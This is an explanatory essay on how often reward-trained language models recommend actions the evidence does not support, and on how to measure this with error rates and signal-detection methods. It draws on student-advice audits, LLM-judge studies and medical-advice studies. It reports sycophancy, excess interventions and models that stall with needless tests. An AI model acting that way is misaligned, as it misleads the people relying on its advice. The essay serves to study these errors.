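# Unsupported recommendations from reward-trained language models, and how far examples and definitions in the prompt correct them

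## What makes a recommendation unsupported

People now ask large language models for advice as well as facts, for example on whether to see a doctor, take a job or step in with a struggling student. A recommendation to act is unsupported when the evidence available to the model does not justify it, whether or not the action later turns out well. One suspected cause is reward training, in which developers adjust a model so that its answers score higher on a signal of human approval. The easiest remedy is to add instructions, definitions or solved examples to the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. Any of these can make a model recommend action less often, but a drop in recommendations does not show that the model has become better at telling which cases need action.

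A hypothetical student is eight weeks into a university course. Her average mark is 68 out of 100, she hands in her work within a day of the deadline, and this is her first attempt at the course. A college uses a model to choose between a call from a tutor, extra course material, a reminder, a lighter load and no action. The model recommends the tutor call, with the justification that early contact builds confidence and stops small problems from growing. This may be true of students in general, but nothing in her record is a reason to call her.

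The fields of that record and the list of actions come from Atkinson (2026), in *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI*, who ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on the records of 800 Open University students and compared its choices with a fixed written rule. The rule prescribes a tutor call for a mark below 40, or below 50 if work also arrives more than 14 days late. It prescribes no action for students who go on to pass with a mark of at least 60 and delays of three days or less, and for anyone whom no other line of the rule catches. On day 56 of the course the rule left 70.1% of students alone, while GPT-4o recommended action for 73.5% of them, a net excess of 43.6 percentage points. Some caution is in order. Atkinson's company sells a competing system, and the paper's figures do not all fit together: its main results credit GPT-4o with matching the rule on 89.8% of students that day, which is arithmetically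 impossible alongside an excess of that size. (A figure of 51.9% elsewhere in the text is possible.)

### Three ways for the advice to fail

The first problem with the tutor call is that no action is needed. To see this, one has to compare the call with doing nothing, which is easy to forget because the call sounds sensible by itself. *DICE* (2026), a study of tutoring models, includes non-intervention among the tutor's possible actions and tests whether each intervention helps the student more than leaving her alone would.

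Models often intervene when they don't need to. In *AI Assistants Overassist*, Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026) had a small model work through 1,500 problems in mathematics, code debugging and brain teasers. A second model, acting as teacher, then read the small model's reasoning fifty characters at a time and chose at each step whether to wait or intervene. The small model had already finished every problem alone, so the researchers knew which ones it could solve without help. On those problems, GPT-5.2 intervened 98% of the time and GPT-OSS-120B 100%, both usually before seeing a hundred characters. When the researchers showed the teachers the whole attempt and told them whether the answer was right, they intervened on fewer than 3% of the solved problems.

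That drop partly reflects hindsight, which no real tutor has. The small model also failed 57% of the problems overall, so guessing that it would need help was fair on average. Acting on that guess at once is hard to defend, because the teacher could have waited and read more. People who played the teacher on thirty of the brain teasers intervened later and less often.

A recommendation can point in a reasonable direction and still be firmer than the evidence allows. Suppose the student's marks had slipped from 75 to 62. A short message asking how she is getting on would be reasonable, but a model that says she needs a tutor immediately has overstated a defensible case. Human experts do this too. *Rational decision making in medicine* (Djulbegovic, Elqayam and Dale, 2017) cites a study of 456 recommendations by World Health Organization guideline panels, in which about 55% of the strong recommendations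 rested on evidence of low or very low quality. Panel members said they wanted to prevent underuse of treatments they believed in and feared that funders would ignore weakly worded recommendations. Only about a fifth of medical recommendations have consistent, high-quality evidence behind them, so a doctor who waited for such evidence would leave many patients untreated. When the evidence is thin, it is often better to word a recommendation more softly and only sometimes better to withhold it.

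Sycophancy means fitting an answer to what the user appears to believe or want, sacrificing accuracy or sound judgement. The model would be sycophantic if the college's adviser had typed "I'm fairly sure she needs a tutor, don't you think?" and it had agreed without weighing the record. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test with three conditions, all of which must hold: the user gives a cue, such as a belief, a preference or a flattering self-description; the answer shifts towards that cue; and the shift reduces the answer's grounding, scrutiny, calibration or completeness. Warmth alone does not meet the test, and neither does agreement with a user who happens to be right. An answer can meet the test without containing a false statement, for example by agreeing to the tutor call while leaving out the prompt submissions.

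By this test the original case is not sycophancy, because the record contained no opinion for the model to agree with. Evidence that approval-based training makes models agree with their users therefore does not by itself explain why a model recommends a call about a student nobody has expressed a view about.

Researchers use the term "sycophancy" more loosely than this. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) collects earlier descriptions. They include Cotra's 2021 description of people who will do anything to make you happy in the short term, and the now popular definition by Sharma and colleagues, a tendency to give answers that match the user's beliefs rather than truthful ones. In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) found five ways of measuring sycophancy and no systematic definition behind them. None of the work they reviewed measured whether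 people found the answers sycophantic.

Some evidence suggests that the word "sycophancy" covers several mechanisms. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) examined the internal activations of several models, mostly on simple arithmetic and factual claims, and found separate directions for agreement with false claims, agreement with true ones, and praise of the user. Pushing the activations along one direction changed that behaviour and barely affected the other two. The study did not test recommendations, but if agreement and flattery can be changed separately this easily, a fix for either may well have no effect on needless tutor calls.

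### Wrong facts and bad luck

A model might also misread the 68 in the record as 38. Atkinson's rule does prescribe a tutor call at 38, so the advice would follow from the facts as the model read them, and the fix would be more accurate reading. In the case of the needless call, the model reads the 68 correctly and still recommends the call. Vennemeyer and colleagues similarly distinguish sycophancy from ignorance. A model that agrees with a user's claim that 18 − 12 is 5 may simply be bad at subtraction, so they analyse only questions that the model answers correctly when nobody has suggested an answer.

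Bad luck is harder to set aside, because people judge decisions by their results even when they know better. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated a classic experiment with 692 participants, who read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. Either he or his physician chose to go ahead. Allowing for the deaths, the operation still adds nearly four years on average, so the choice looks sound. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 if they had read that the operation succeeded and 0.45 if it failed. Participants who said that outcomes should not count showed the same bias.

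Anyone who grades a model's advice can make the same mistake. If the student with 68 withdraws in week ten after a death in her family, leaving her alone in week eight was still right, given what the record showed then. Atkinson's rule involves some hindsight because it uses the final course result, which nobody has on day 56. But the result can change the verdict only for students who have a mark of 60 or more, submit promptly, and either have a mark under 65 with fewer than 200 clicks on the course website or have several earlier attempts and a heavy study load. The rule prescribes no action for the student in the example, whether she passes or fails.

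### When acting is worth it

How much evidence is enough depends on the stakes. Let p be the probability that the student needs the call. If she needs it, calling brings a benefit b compared with not calling. If she does not, calling has a cost c compared with not calling. On average, then, the call is worth

p × b − (1 − p) × c

and this is above zero exactly when

p > c / (b + c).

Pauker and Kassirer introduced this threshold to medicine. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives it in the equivalent form 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating the sick and H is the net harm of treating the healthy.

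With b = 4 and c = 1, the threshold is 1/5, so the college should call whenever the probability of need is above 20%. With b = 1 and c = 4, the threshold is 4/5, so the college should call only if the probability is above 80%. If 100 students each have a 30% chance of needing a call and the college can't tell them apart, calling all of them at b = 4 and c = 1 gains 30 × 4 = 120 and loses 70 × 1 = 70, for a net gain of 50. The college is right to make all 100 calls, even though 70 are unnecessary. At b = 1 and c = 4, the same calls gain 30 and lose 280, for a net loss of 250.

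Frequent recommendations therefore don't prove bad judgement when missing a case would do serious harm. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* points out that doctors treat possible malaria early but want near certainty before they start chemotherapy. For suspected tuberculosis, Djulbegovic, Elqayam and Dale report an estimated benefit-to-harm ratio of about 36, which puts the threshold at 1/37, or 2.7%. A doctor who followed it would mostly treat people without the disease. The three authors doubt that this is rational, and note that the threshold rose to between 20% and 60% once researchers took regret into account. The threshold also depends heavily on what c includes. For a tutor call, c should include the 20 to 45 minutes of staff time that Atkinson allows for each contact, and the effect of students learning to ignore the college's messages.

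The rule assumes that no further information is available, but a model can often ask a question or wait. The values of b and c also depend on the person who lives with the result, so two patients with the same illness may weigh the same side effect differently. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues describe another problem that arises when the condition is defined by the outcome that the action should prevent. If "needs a call" means "will fail without one", the risk of failing is counted twice, once in p and once in b. They propose dropping p and acting when the risk of the bad outcome exceeds the harm of acting divided by the proportion of that risk that acting removes. If a call does as much harm as a 2-percentage-point rise in the risk of failing, and removes a fifth of that risk, it is worth making for students whose risk is above 10%.

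A model's threshold is how strong the case for acting must look before the model recommends action. Its discrimination is how well it separates cases that need action from cases that do not, whatever its threshold. In the group of 100, perfect discrimination would let the college call only the 30 students who need it and gain 120 instead of 50. Shifting the threshold could not achieve this while all the students look alike. GPT-4o's 73.5% could come from a low threshold, poor discrimination, or both. Atkinson's rule assigns no values to b and c, so a college that especially wanted to avoid missing a struggling student might defend some of the extra calls.

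### How developers make an assistant, and what a prompt adds

To build an assistant, developers first train a network to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives, and may well follow a question with more questions. Developers then tune it on example answers so that it responds like an assistant. In the last stage, reward training, people compare answers to the same request, developers train a reward model to predict which answer people would prefer, and they adjust the assistant towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Batzner and colleagues describe the aim of this stage as human approval, which may differ from truth or usefulness.

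Excessive advice could enter at any of these stages. Atkinson attributes it to the text the model was first trained on, because writing about education is mostly about helping and rarely includes statements like "this student is fine; do nothing." This explanation is plausible, but the paper does not test it. If it is right, reward training is at most a contributing cause.

A prompt changes the model's input without changing the trained model. A zero-shot prompt states the task and gives no solved examples. For instance, it might provide a student's record and ask the model to choose one of five actions. A label definition adds a statement of when an answer applies, for instance that "no action" is right for a mark of at least 60 with work no more than three days late. A demonstration is a solved example, such as another student's full record followed by the answer "no action". A prompt with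 several demonstrations is called few-shot.

Adding examples to the prompt can raise a model's score substantially. *Do LLMs Reliably Identify Correct Information Units in Aphasic Discourse?* (2026) tested how well small models could mark the words that conveyed correct information in transcripts of people with aphasia, a language impairment that usually follows brain damage. The models were scored on F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of marked words that were right with the share of right words that were marked. Compared with a prompt without examples, a prompt with them raised Llama-3.1-8B from 0.620 to 0.817, Mistral-7B from 0.549 to 0.776 and Qwen2.5-7B from 0.385 to 0.782. A fixed set of examples worked as well as examples selected for each passage. But F1 also depends on how readily a model marks words, so a model that had been marking too few could raise its score by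 marking more, without getting any better at telling which ones were right.

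## Measuring how often a model recommends without support

To tell whether a model that recommends action less often has also become better at judging when action is needed, a tester has to count its unnecessary recommendations separately from the cases where it should have recommended action but didn't. This requires cases with known answers, and much of the difficulty is in getting the cases and the answers right.

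### Setting up the test

The tester needs a reference standard to score each recommendation against. This can be an expert panel, a guideline, a written rule or a later outcome. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a panel for medical advice. Three physicians read each case independently, and the majority answer counted as correct. Individual physicians matched the majority on 90.5% of decisions, so even a very good model would probably disagree with the majority sometimes.

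Old records may not show whether a model's recommendations are justified, though using them as a standard would probably take less work. Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, had a model look for medication problems in patient records from Britain's public health service. Staff had coded earlier medication reviews as finding a problem or finding none. Within three months, medication changed for 30.8% of the patients with a coded problem and 30.2% of those without, so the codes could not serve as a standard.

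The researchers had an experienced clinician judge each patient with the model's answer in view. The clinician and the model agreed on whether there was a problem in 95.7% of patients. Based on repeated runs of the model, the researchers had expected agreement in no more than 87.8%, and they suspect that seeing the answer swayed the clinician. It is safer to have experts write down their own judgement before they see the model's answer.

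The test must include enough cases in which doing nothing is right. Normand and colleagues tested a model on 277 patients, of whom 71 needed no change. The model flagged 12 of the 71, or 16.9%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 27%. The share of flags that are right also depends on how many patients have a problem. The researchers deliberately sampled many high-risk patients, so about three quarters of the 277 had a problem and 94.5% of the model's flags were right. If only one patient in ten had a problem, about 40% of the flags would be right at the same error rates.

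When the evidence is inconclusive, the model needs a way to indicate that. Gourabathina and colleagues allowed only yes or no to each of three questions: whether the patient could manage at home, should come in, and should get a test or referral. But a middle answer helps only if the model uses it. In *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), models checked treatment recommendations for tumour boards, the panels of specialists who plan cancer treatment, and labelled each one supported, partially supported or unsupported. GPT-4o with a checklist caught 98% of the unsupported recommendations, but it mislabelled all 60 of the partially supported ones, calling 31 supported and 29 unsupported. Its overall safety score was 90.1, close to the 92.4 of the study's own system, so the score alone would not have revealed the problem.

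Models also answer the same case differently on different runs. When Normand and colleagues ran their model ten times, it flagged the same patients again 96.4% of the time, but patients it had not flagged at first stayed unflagged only 62.9% of the time. A single run can therefore understate how often a model flags patients. Gourabathina and colleagues ran each model three times and took the majority answer. This reduces the variation, but a patient who asks once gets the answer from a single run, which may differ from the majority answer.

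Three figures then describe the result. The false-recommendation rate is the share of cases needing no action in which the model recommends some. The miss rate is the share of cases needing action in which it recommends none. Net over-recommendation is the share of all cases in which the model recommends action, minus the share that need it. Correct recommendations count in both of these shares and cancel out, so

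net over-recommendation = (needless recommendations − misses) / all cases

A model can therefore have a net figure of zero while making many mistakes of both kinds.

Reporting only one kind of mistake can mislead. In *RealICU* (2026), a test of advice about intensive-care patients, an agent built on GPT-5.4 beat a simpler system by more than 20 points at including a right action among its top five suggestions. But its rate of harmful suggestions was about twice as high (0.473 against 0.234).

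### Threshold and discrimination in 1,000 cases

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 cases need action, and that the model gives each case a score for how strongly the evidence seems to favor acting. It recommends action whenever the score exceeds a cut-off. Scores for the 700 cases that need no action follow a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Scores for the 300 that need action follow the same curve shifted up by 1.5. Psychologists call this distance d′ ("d-prime") and use it to measure discrimination. In every row of the table, d′ is 1.5 and only the cut-off changes.

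| Cut-off | Recommendations | Needless | Misses | Net over-recommendation | False-recommendation rate | Miss rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 630 | 350 | 20 | +33.0 points | 50% | 7% | 63.0% |
| 1.0 | 318 | 111 | 93 | +1.8 points | 16% | 31% | 79.6% |
| 1.5 | 197 | 47 | 150 | −10.3 points | 7% | 50% | 80.3% |

At a cut-off of 1.0, the model recommends action almost exactly as often as it should, but it still makes 111 needless recommendations and misses 93 people who need help. These errors nearly cancel out, so the net figure doesn't show that the problem remains.

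Suppose a developer adds a cautious instruction to the prompt, and the cut-off rises from 0 to 1.0. Needless recommendations fall by 239, misses rise by 73, and accuracy rises from 63% to almost 80%. The model separates the cases exactly as well as before, though the developer might well report that its judgment has improved. Raising the cut-off again to 1.5 hardly changes accuracy, but the model then misses half of the people who need action.

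A model that discriminates better, with a d′ of 2.5, would recommend action in 299 cases at a cut-off of 1.5, with 47 needless recommendations and 48 misses. The net figure is again close to zero, but the model would make fewer than half as many mistakes as at d′ = 1.5 with a cut-off of 1.0.

The strictest cut-off is not necessarily the best. In one version of the tutor call, a needed action brings a benefit of 4 and a needless one subtracts 1. A cut-off of 0 then gives a net benefit of 770, compared with 719 at 1.0 and 553 at 1.5. A tester who does not know these values can report both error rates and let someone who does know them choose the cut-off.

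Accuracy has the same problem in real tests. In the study by Gourabathina and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B had nearly equal accuracy, at 89.7% and 89.9%. Balanced accuracy averages the share of correct answers among "yes" cases and the share among "no" cases. On this measure, Llama scored below 0.74 on each of the three questions, while Qwen scored at least 0.83.

Models with similar balanced accuracy can also make opposite errors. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared two models on a test of whether to call a software tool. Gemma-2-9b had a balanced accuracy of 0.65 and Phi-3.5-mini 0.64, but Gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi called it in most cases, including many where it should not have. The two were about equally good at telling when the tool should be called, so Gemma needed a lower threshold for calling it and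 Phi a higher one.

A tester can estimate both quantities from the two error rates. Let z(p) be the point on a standard normal curve that has a share p of the curve below it, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.933) = 1.5. Then

d′ = z(1 − miss rate) − z(false-recommendation rate)

threshold = −½ × [z(1 − miss rate) + z(false-recommendation rate)]

The formula measures the threshold from the midpoint between the two curves, so a positive value means the model is reluctant to act. At the cut-off of 1.0, d′ is 0.5 − (−1) = 1.5 and the threshold is 0.25. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies these formulas to refusals of unsafe requests, with a correction for rates of exactly 0 or 1, where z is infinite. The model that Normand and colleagues tested would need this correction, because it missed none of the 206 patients with a problem.

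The formulas assume that both curves are equally wide, which may be false. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) tested this assumption on models' confidence in their answers, and it failed for every model. Equal widths would give a slope of 1 when z(hit rate) is plotted against z(false-alarm rate), but the slopes ranged from 0.52 to 0.84.

If the slope for recommendations were 0.6, tightening the threshold until the false-recommendation rate fell from 50% to 7% would raise the calculated d′ by about 0.6, with no real gain in discrimination. A prompt that only made the model more cautious would then appear to have improved its judgement. A better method is to ask the model for the probability that action is needed in each case and try every cut-off on the answers. The tester can then calculate how often a randomly chosen case that needs action gets a higher probability than one that doesn't.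 For the model in the table, this figure is about 86%, whatever its cut-off.

The wording of the question can also distort the measured threshold. Dong and colleagues asked open models about physical situations, such as whether to use a humidifier in a very dry or a dangerously wet room. Of the 21 models whose threshold they could measure well, 18 approved the action less often than they should have. The researchers then reversed the question for some models, for example by asking whether using the tool would be a mistake. This showed that four models had a strong preference for the word "No" and a roughly neutral threshold. A tester can guard against this by phrasing some questions so that "yes" means taking no action.

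These results are also evidence that language models don't favour action in every domain. A model's threshold on the physical questions did not reliably predict its threshold on other tests of when to act, so testers who care about medical or student advice need to measure the threshold on that kind of advice.

### An audit of advice about students

Atkinson compared six set-ups, or arms, with the written rule on days 14, 28, 56 and 112 of the course. In arms A to C, GPT-4o chose the action without solved examples. Arms D to F used small classifiers trained on the rule's answers for 2,240 students. The last four columns of the table give net over-recommendation in percentage points.

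| Arm | What chose the action | Day 14 | Day 28 | Day 56 | Day 112 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | GPT-4o with retrieved text | +26.8 | −9.0 | +28.2 | +27.5 |
| B | GPT-4o with database queries and retrieved text | +5.3 | +3.4 | +30.6 | +15.0 |
| C | GPT-4o with twelve values from the student's record | +22.9 | +0.1 | +43.6 | +42.9 |
| D | Small neural network; GPT-4o wrote the explanation | +0.2 | +8.7 | +1.7 | +1.5 |
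| E | The same network; a locally run model wrote the explanation | +0.2 | +8.7 | +1.7 | +1.5 |
| F | XGBoost, a method that combines decision trees | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

The contrast is weaker evidence than it appears, because arms D to F had learned the rule and GPT-4o had not been told it. A human adviser who had never seen the rule would also depart from it. Atkinson wrote the rule and describes it as a proxy that nobody has checked against real advisers' judgement. Atkinson's company also develops the system tested in arms D and E.

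Some of arm C's extra calls may also come from misreading the record. Its twelve values were on a scale from 0 to 1, so a three-day delay, on a range of up to thirty days, would appear as 0.1. Atkinson concedes that GPT-4o may handle such numbers poorly. Arms A and B received the records in ordinary language, and their excess on day 56 was about 30 points, compared with 44 for arm C.

On day 56, arm C made 735 recommendations per 1,000 students when 299 were due, so its needless recommendations outnumbered its misses by 436. Even if it missed nobody, it was wrong about at least 436 students, so its accuracy was at most 56.4%. Choosing the wrong kind of action would lower its accuracy further. This limit rules out the 89.8% in Atkinson's main results table, but not the 51.9% in the text.

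Other figures in that table fail the same check. Given Arm C's excess, its accuracy can be at most 77.1% on day 14 and 57.1% on day 112, but the table gives 79.9% and 89.2%. The figures in the text, 67.5% for day 14 and 58.1% for day 28, are within their limits. This makes the text more believable than the table, but the arithmetic doesn't prove the text correct.

The 43-point gap, which Atkinson calls a "false-positive intervention rate", is a difference between two shares of all students. The false-recommendation rate divides needless recommendations by the number of students who needed nothing. At least 436 of those 701 students got a recommendation, so the rate is at least 62%. Atkinson's estimate of about 4,360 needless contacts per 10,000 students is also a minimum.

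If the accuracy of 51.9% is right, Arm C made 481 mistakes per 1,000 students, including any wrong choices between actions. At most 22 of these can be misses and at most 458 can be needless recommendations, so the false-recommendation rate would be between 62% and 65% and the miss rate below 8%. These rates correspond to a d′ of at least about 1. GPT-4o would then have some ability to tell the students apart, but would use a much lower threshold for recommending than the rule does.

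In other arms, the net figure can be small even when the model often departs from the rule. On day 28, arm B matched the rule for only 58.2% of students, although its net over-recommendation was just 3.4 points. Some of the mismatches were probably wrong choices between actions, but many could also have been needless recommendations and missed ones, which cancel out in the net figure.

The same is true of the network in arms D and E. Its average excess was 2.6 points, but it recommended action for 13% of the students who needed none under the rule, and it chose the tutor call for only 55% of those who should have had one. These figures come from a second run on different students. In the first run, Atkinson mistakenly exported an untrained version of the network, which matched the rule on 8.6% of students on day 14. The second run's overall accuracy of 93.6% is also hard to reconcile with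 the other figures, because it is possible only if no more than about 45% of the cases needed no action. Under the rule, 70% of the original students needed no action on day 56.

The day-14 results for GPT-4o are the least reliable. In the table of net figures, the rule prescribes action for 10.3% of students on that date, but in a later prompt test it prescribes tutor calls for 93.0%. Some students appear more than once in the later test, but that cannot explain such a large gap. Perhaps students who had no mark yet were given a zero, which would trigger a tutor call. If 93% is closer to correct, GPT-4o cannot have exceeded the rule by 23 points.

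The paper also has two sets of figures for how often GPT-4o changed its answer between runs. For arm C they are 6.6% and 0.2%, so it is unclear whether repeated runs matter in this setting. Atkinson states that the results for each student accompany the paper, and counting the needless recommendations and misses in those files would settle most of these conflicts. Until someone publishes that count, the audit supports only the conclusion that on days 56 and 112, three GPT-4o set-ups recommended action considerably more often than a rule they had not seen.

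### Why a language-model judge can miss the fault

Expert panels are slow and expensive, so developers often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. The judge reads each recommendation together with its explanation. A needless tutor call can come with a fluent, plausible explanation, while "no action" leaves little to explain.

Atkinson had a judge score arms A to E with DeepEval, an open-source evaluation tool, on whether the action suited the student and whether the reasoning was actionable. The second criterion seems likely to favour advice to do something. Arms D and E are the cleanest test because the same network chose their actions and only the writer of the explanation differed. Arm D scored 0.849 and arm E scored 0.918, a difference that must come from the writing or from chance.

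The judge also scored arm B above arm A, although arm A matched the rule more often on all four dates. Atkinson concludes that the judge does not detect needless intervention. One judge and five arms are too little evidence for that conclusion, especially as the scores come in two versions. Arm C scores 0.899 in one and 0.710 in the other, so it is unclear how highly the judge rated the arm with the largest excess. But arm B outscores arm A in both versions, which shows that a higher judge score need not mean better decisions.

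*BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) found more direct evidence that model judges favor actionable advice. The study used 620 pairs of answers, each with one correct and one subtly wrong. A second model rewrote each wrong answer to appeal to a suspected bias while keeping its conclusion, and the researchers checked whether the judge, Qwen3-8B, then chose the wrong answer more often. One suspected bias was "action bias", a preference for specific, actionable advice even when the situation calls for caution. Appealing to it raised the judge's error rate from 36.7% to 40.5%, and appealing to a similar preference for actionable information raised it from 36.6% to 41.8%.

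These effects are small, at about 24 and 32 extra mistakes in 620 pairs. Making the wrong answers more elaborate had a larger effect, raising the error rate to 46.8%. The pairs tested knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, and none compared a justified "do nothing" with a needless intervention. The study therefore makes it plausible that a judge would favour the tutor call, but does not show how often.

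A judge that approves too readily also makes differences between models look smaller. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested judges on feedback about 366 faulty programs written by school students. The judges recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. If a judge of advice passed 96% of good recommendations and 75% of bad ones, a model whose recommendations are good half the time would get a pass rate of 85.5%. A model whose recommendations are good 80% of the time would get 91.8%, so a real improvement of 30 points would show up as about 6 points.

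*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends measuring the judge's errors on a set of answers that people have also marked. If the judge passes a share q₁ of the good answers and rejects a share q₀ of the bad ones, then

true share of good answers = (pass rate + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

For the advice judge just described, the denominator is 0.21, so an error of one point in the pass rate becomes an error of almost five points in the corrected rate. Estimates from a judge this lenient therefore remain imprecise even after correction. The marked set must also include needless recommendations with good explanations, because a judge may assess these less accurately than obvious mistakes.

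Giving the judge the expert's answer makes its task easier. Normand and colleagues did this when they compared several models, and the judge's scores varied only about a fifth as much between runs as the medication model's output. Consistent scores can still be wrong. When the model has to choose from a fixed list that includes "no action", as in Atkinson's study, the tester can compare each choice directly with the reference standard, without a judge.

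## What studies find in medicine and personal advice

Studies comparing language models with doctors have found that models sometimes recommend treatments and tests that specialists would not, and sometimes leave out advice that a patient needs. The best-known study of personal advice measured how readily models approve of what a user has done or plans to do, which is slightly different from making a recommendation.

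### Treatment for brain aneurysms

An aneurysm is a bulge in the wall of an artery. One in the brain may burst, but the procedures that prevent this are also risky, so specialists often monitor it instead. Narayan, Mariajoseph and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations*, collected 67 cases from an Australian hospital, where a team of specialists had advised observation for 49 patients and treatment for 18.

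The researchers gave each case to ChatGPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 in four versions. One was a clinician's description, and another was a neutral account in the patient's voice. In the other two, the patient also expressed a fear, in one case of the treatment and in the other of leaving the aneurysm untreated. Each model answered each version five times, and the researchers used the majority answer.

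When the models made a definite recommendation, it matched the team's for 71.6% to 80.0% of patients, depending on the model and the framing. A model that always recommended observation would have matched the team's for 73.1%, so agreement alone reveals little. ChatGPT recommended treatment significantly more often than the team under all four framings. Gemini did so only with the clinician's description, and Claude did not do so under any framing.

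The published agreement rates and treatment totals are enough to calculate how many mistakes of each kind the model made. In each cell below, the first number is how many patients the model recommended treating against the team's advice. The second is how many patients the team wanted to treat and the model did not. The number in brackets is how many patients the model gave no clear recommendation for.

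| Framing | ChatGPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician's description | 14 and 3 (0) | 16 and 2 (0) | 12 and 7 (0) |
| Patient, neutral | 14 and 3 (0) | 9 and 5 (4) | 12 and 4 (4) |
| Patient, afraid of treatment | 15 and 3 (1) | 12 and 5 (1) | 8 and 4 (13) |
| Patient, afraid of no treatment | 16 and 2 (0) | 10 and 5 (6) | 8 and 4 (7) |

Claude's lack of a significant preference doesn't mean its judgement was better. With the clinician's description, its mistakes were more evenly balanced than the other models' mainly because it missed more of the patients who needed treatment (7 of 18, compared with 3 for ChatGPT and 2 for Gemini). Needless treatments outnumber misses in every cell of the table, so Claude might well have shown a significant preference in a larger study.

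Gemini's net excess fell from 14 patients to 4 between the first two rows, apparently because putting the case in the patient's voice made it more reluctant to recommend treatment. Its threshold rose from about −0.4 to 0.2. There is no sign that it became better at picking out the patients who needed treatment, since d′, the measure of discrimination, fell from about 1.7 to 1.4. The numbers are small, and the second estimate leaves out the four undecided cases.

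Sycophancy explains little of the excess. A sycophantic model should recommend treatment more often to patients who fear going without it. Compared with the neutral account, ChatGPT's recommendations for treatment rose only from 29 to 32 when patients expressed that fear, while Gemini's fell from 21 to 20 and Claude's from 24 to 19. When patients said they were afraid of treatment, Gemini recommended it to three more of them than in the neutral account.

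Claude's recommendations became less clear when the prompt expressed fear of treatment. Ten patients went from a recommendation for treatment to no clear recommendation, and none went in the other direction. With this framing, Claude gave no clear recommendation for 7 of the 18 patients whom the team wanted to treat, compared with 6 of the other 49.

All of these figures were calculated by taking one team's decisions as correct. Narayan and colleagues chose aneurysms because the decision is finely balanced, so ChatGPT's excess would be smaller if compared with a team that operated more readily.

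### Extra tests and treatment for cancer

Yim, Damm and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for cancer in *Challenges in AI Based Tumor Board Case Summarization and Recommendations*. They gave models patients' clinical notes and had them predict what tumour boards had recommended. Medical annotators then counted the separate recommendations in two sets of cases.

At a regional cancer centre in the United States, the board made an average of 1.8 recommendations per patient, compared with 2.3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3.2 for GPT-4.1, 4.0 for DeepSeek-R1 and 4.7 for Qwen-Plus. For lymphoma and prostate cancer patients in Washington state, a second board averaged 1.9, compared with 3.3 for Gemma 4 and 5.1 for gpt-oss-120b. The models' excess was smaller for steps to take immediately. Both boards averaged 1.3 of these, and DeepSeek-R1 averaged 1.0 at the first centre.

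The models also recommended tests and treatment together as immediate steps more often than the board did. In the Washington cases, the board recommended both for 12% of patients, compared with 41% for Gemma and 60% for gpt-oss-120b. One board asked only for a biopsy of a hip bone lesion, while Gemma recommended radiotherapy and continued immunotherapy.

Some of this excess probably comes from format, since a board may record its decision in a single line and leave out routine care, while a model writes out a complete plan. Other errors came from misreading the case. One board thought lymphoma unlikely and planned to follow the patient with MRI scans, but Gemma described a lymphoma that had spread to the brain and recommended whole-brain radiation. That treatment would be drastic for the patient, but because Gemma had the diagnosis wrong, the error doesn't show that it recommends radiation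 on little evidence.

A smaller study, *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* (Buhr, Müller and colleagues, 2026), looked at what happens when a tumor board sees models' advice. Two small models running on an ordinary laptop made recommendations for 17 patients at a German hospital. The board read these after making its own decision.

One of the models, gpt-oss-20b, recommended too many tests and too little treatment. For eight patients it mentioned PET-CT, a whole-body scan that can show where a cancer has spread, and for five more it required the scan before giving further advice. The board had recommended a PET-CT for one patient, and one other had already had the scan. In seven cases the model gave no clear treatment recommendation and suggested more examinations instead.

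In one case, the other model, Gemma 3, correctly pointed out an incidental finding on a scan that nobody had followed up, and the board changed its recommendation. Counting every departure from the board as a mistake would have marked this suggestion as unsupported. The board's members also found that the models sometimes wrongly recommended additional treatment after surgery for patients without risk factors and sometimes wrongly left it out for patients who had them.

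### Harmful omissions in real consultations

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, tested 31 models on 100 real cases in which a primary-care doctor had asked a specialist for advice. The researchers listed possible actions for each case, 4,249 in all, and three physicians rated every action for its balance of benefit and harm. A model could make a mistake by recommending a harmful action, such as prescribing opioids for a simple urinary infection, or by leaving out a beneficial one, such as offering an antibiotic for the same infection.

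Omissions made up 76.6% of the severely harmful errors, and harmful recommendations made up the other 23.4%. Among all harmful errors, including mild ones, 50.2% were omissions. The 76.6% figure has received more attention, but the list of actions accounts for part of it. When the researchers picked actions at random, 63.9% of the severe errors were omissions, about 13 percentage points below the models' share.

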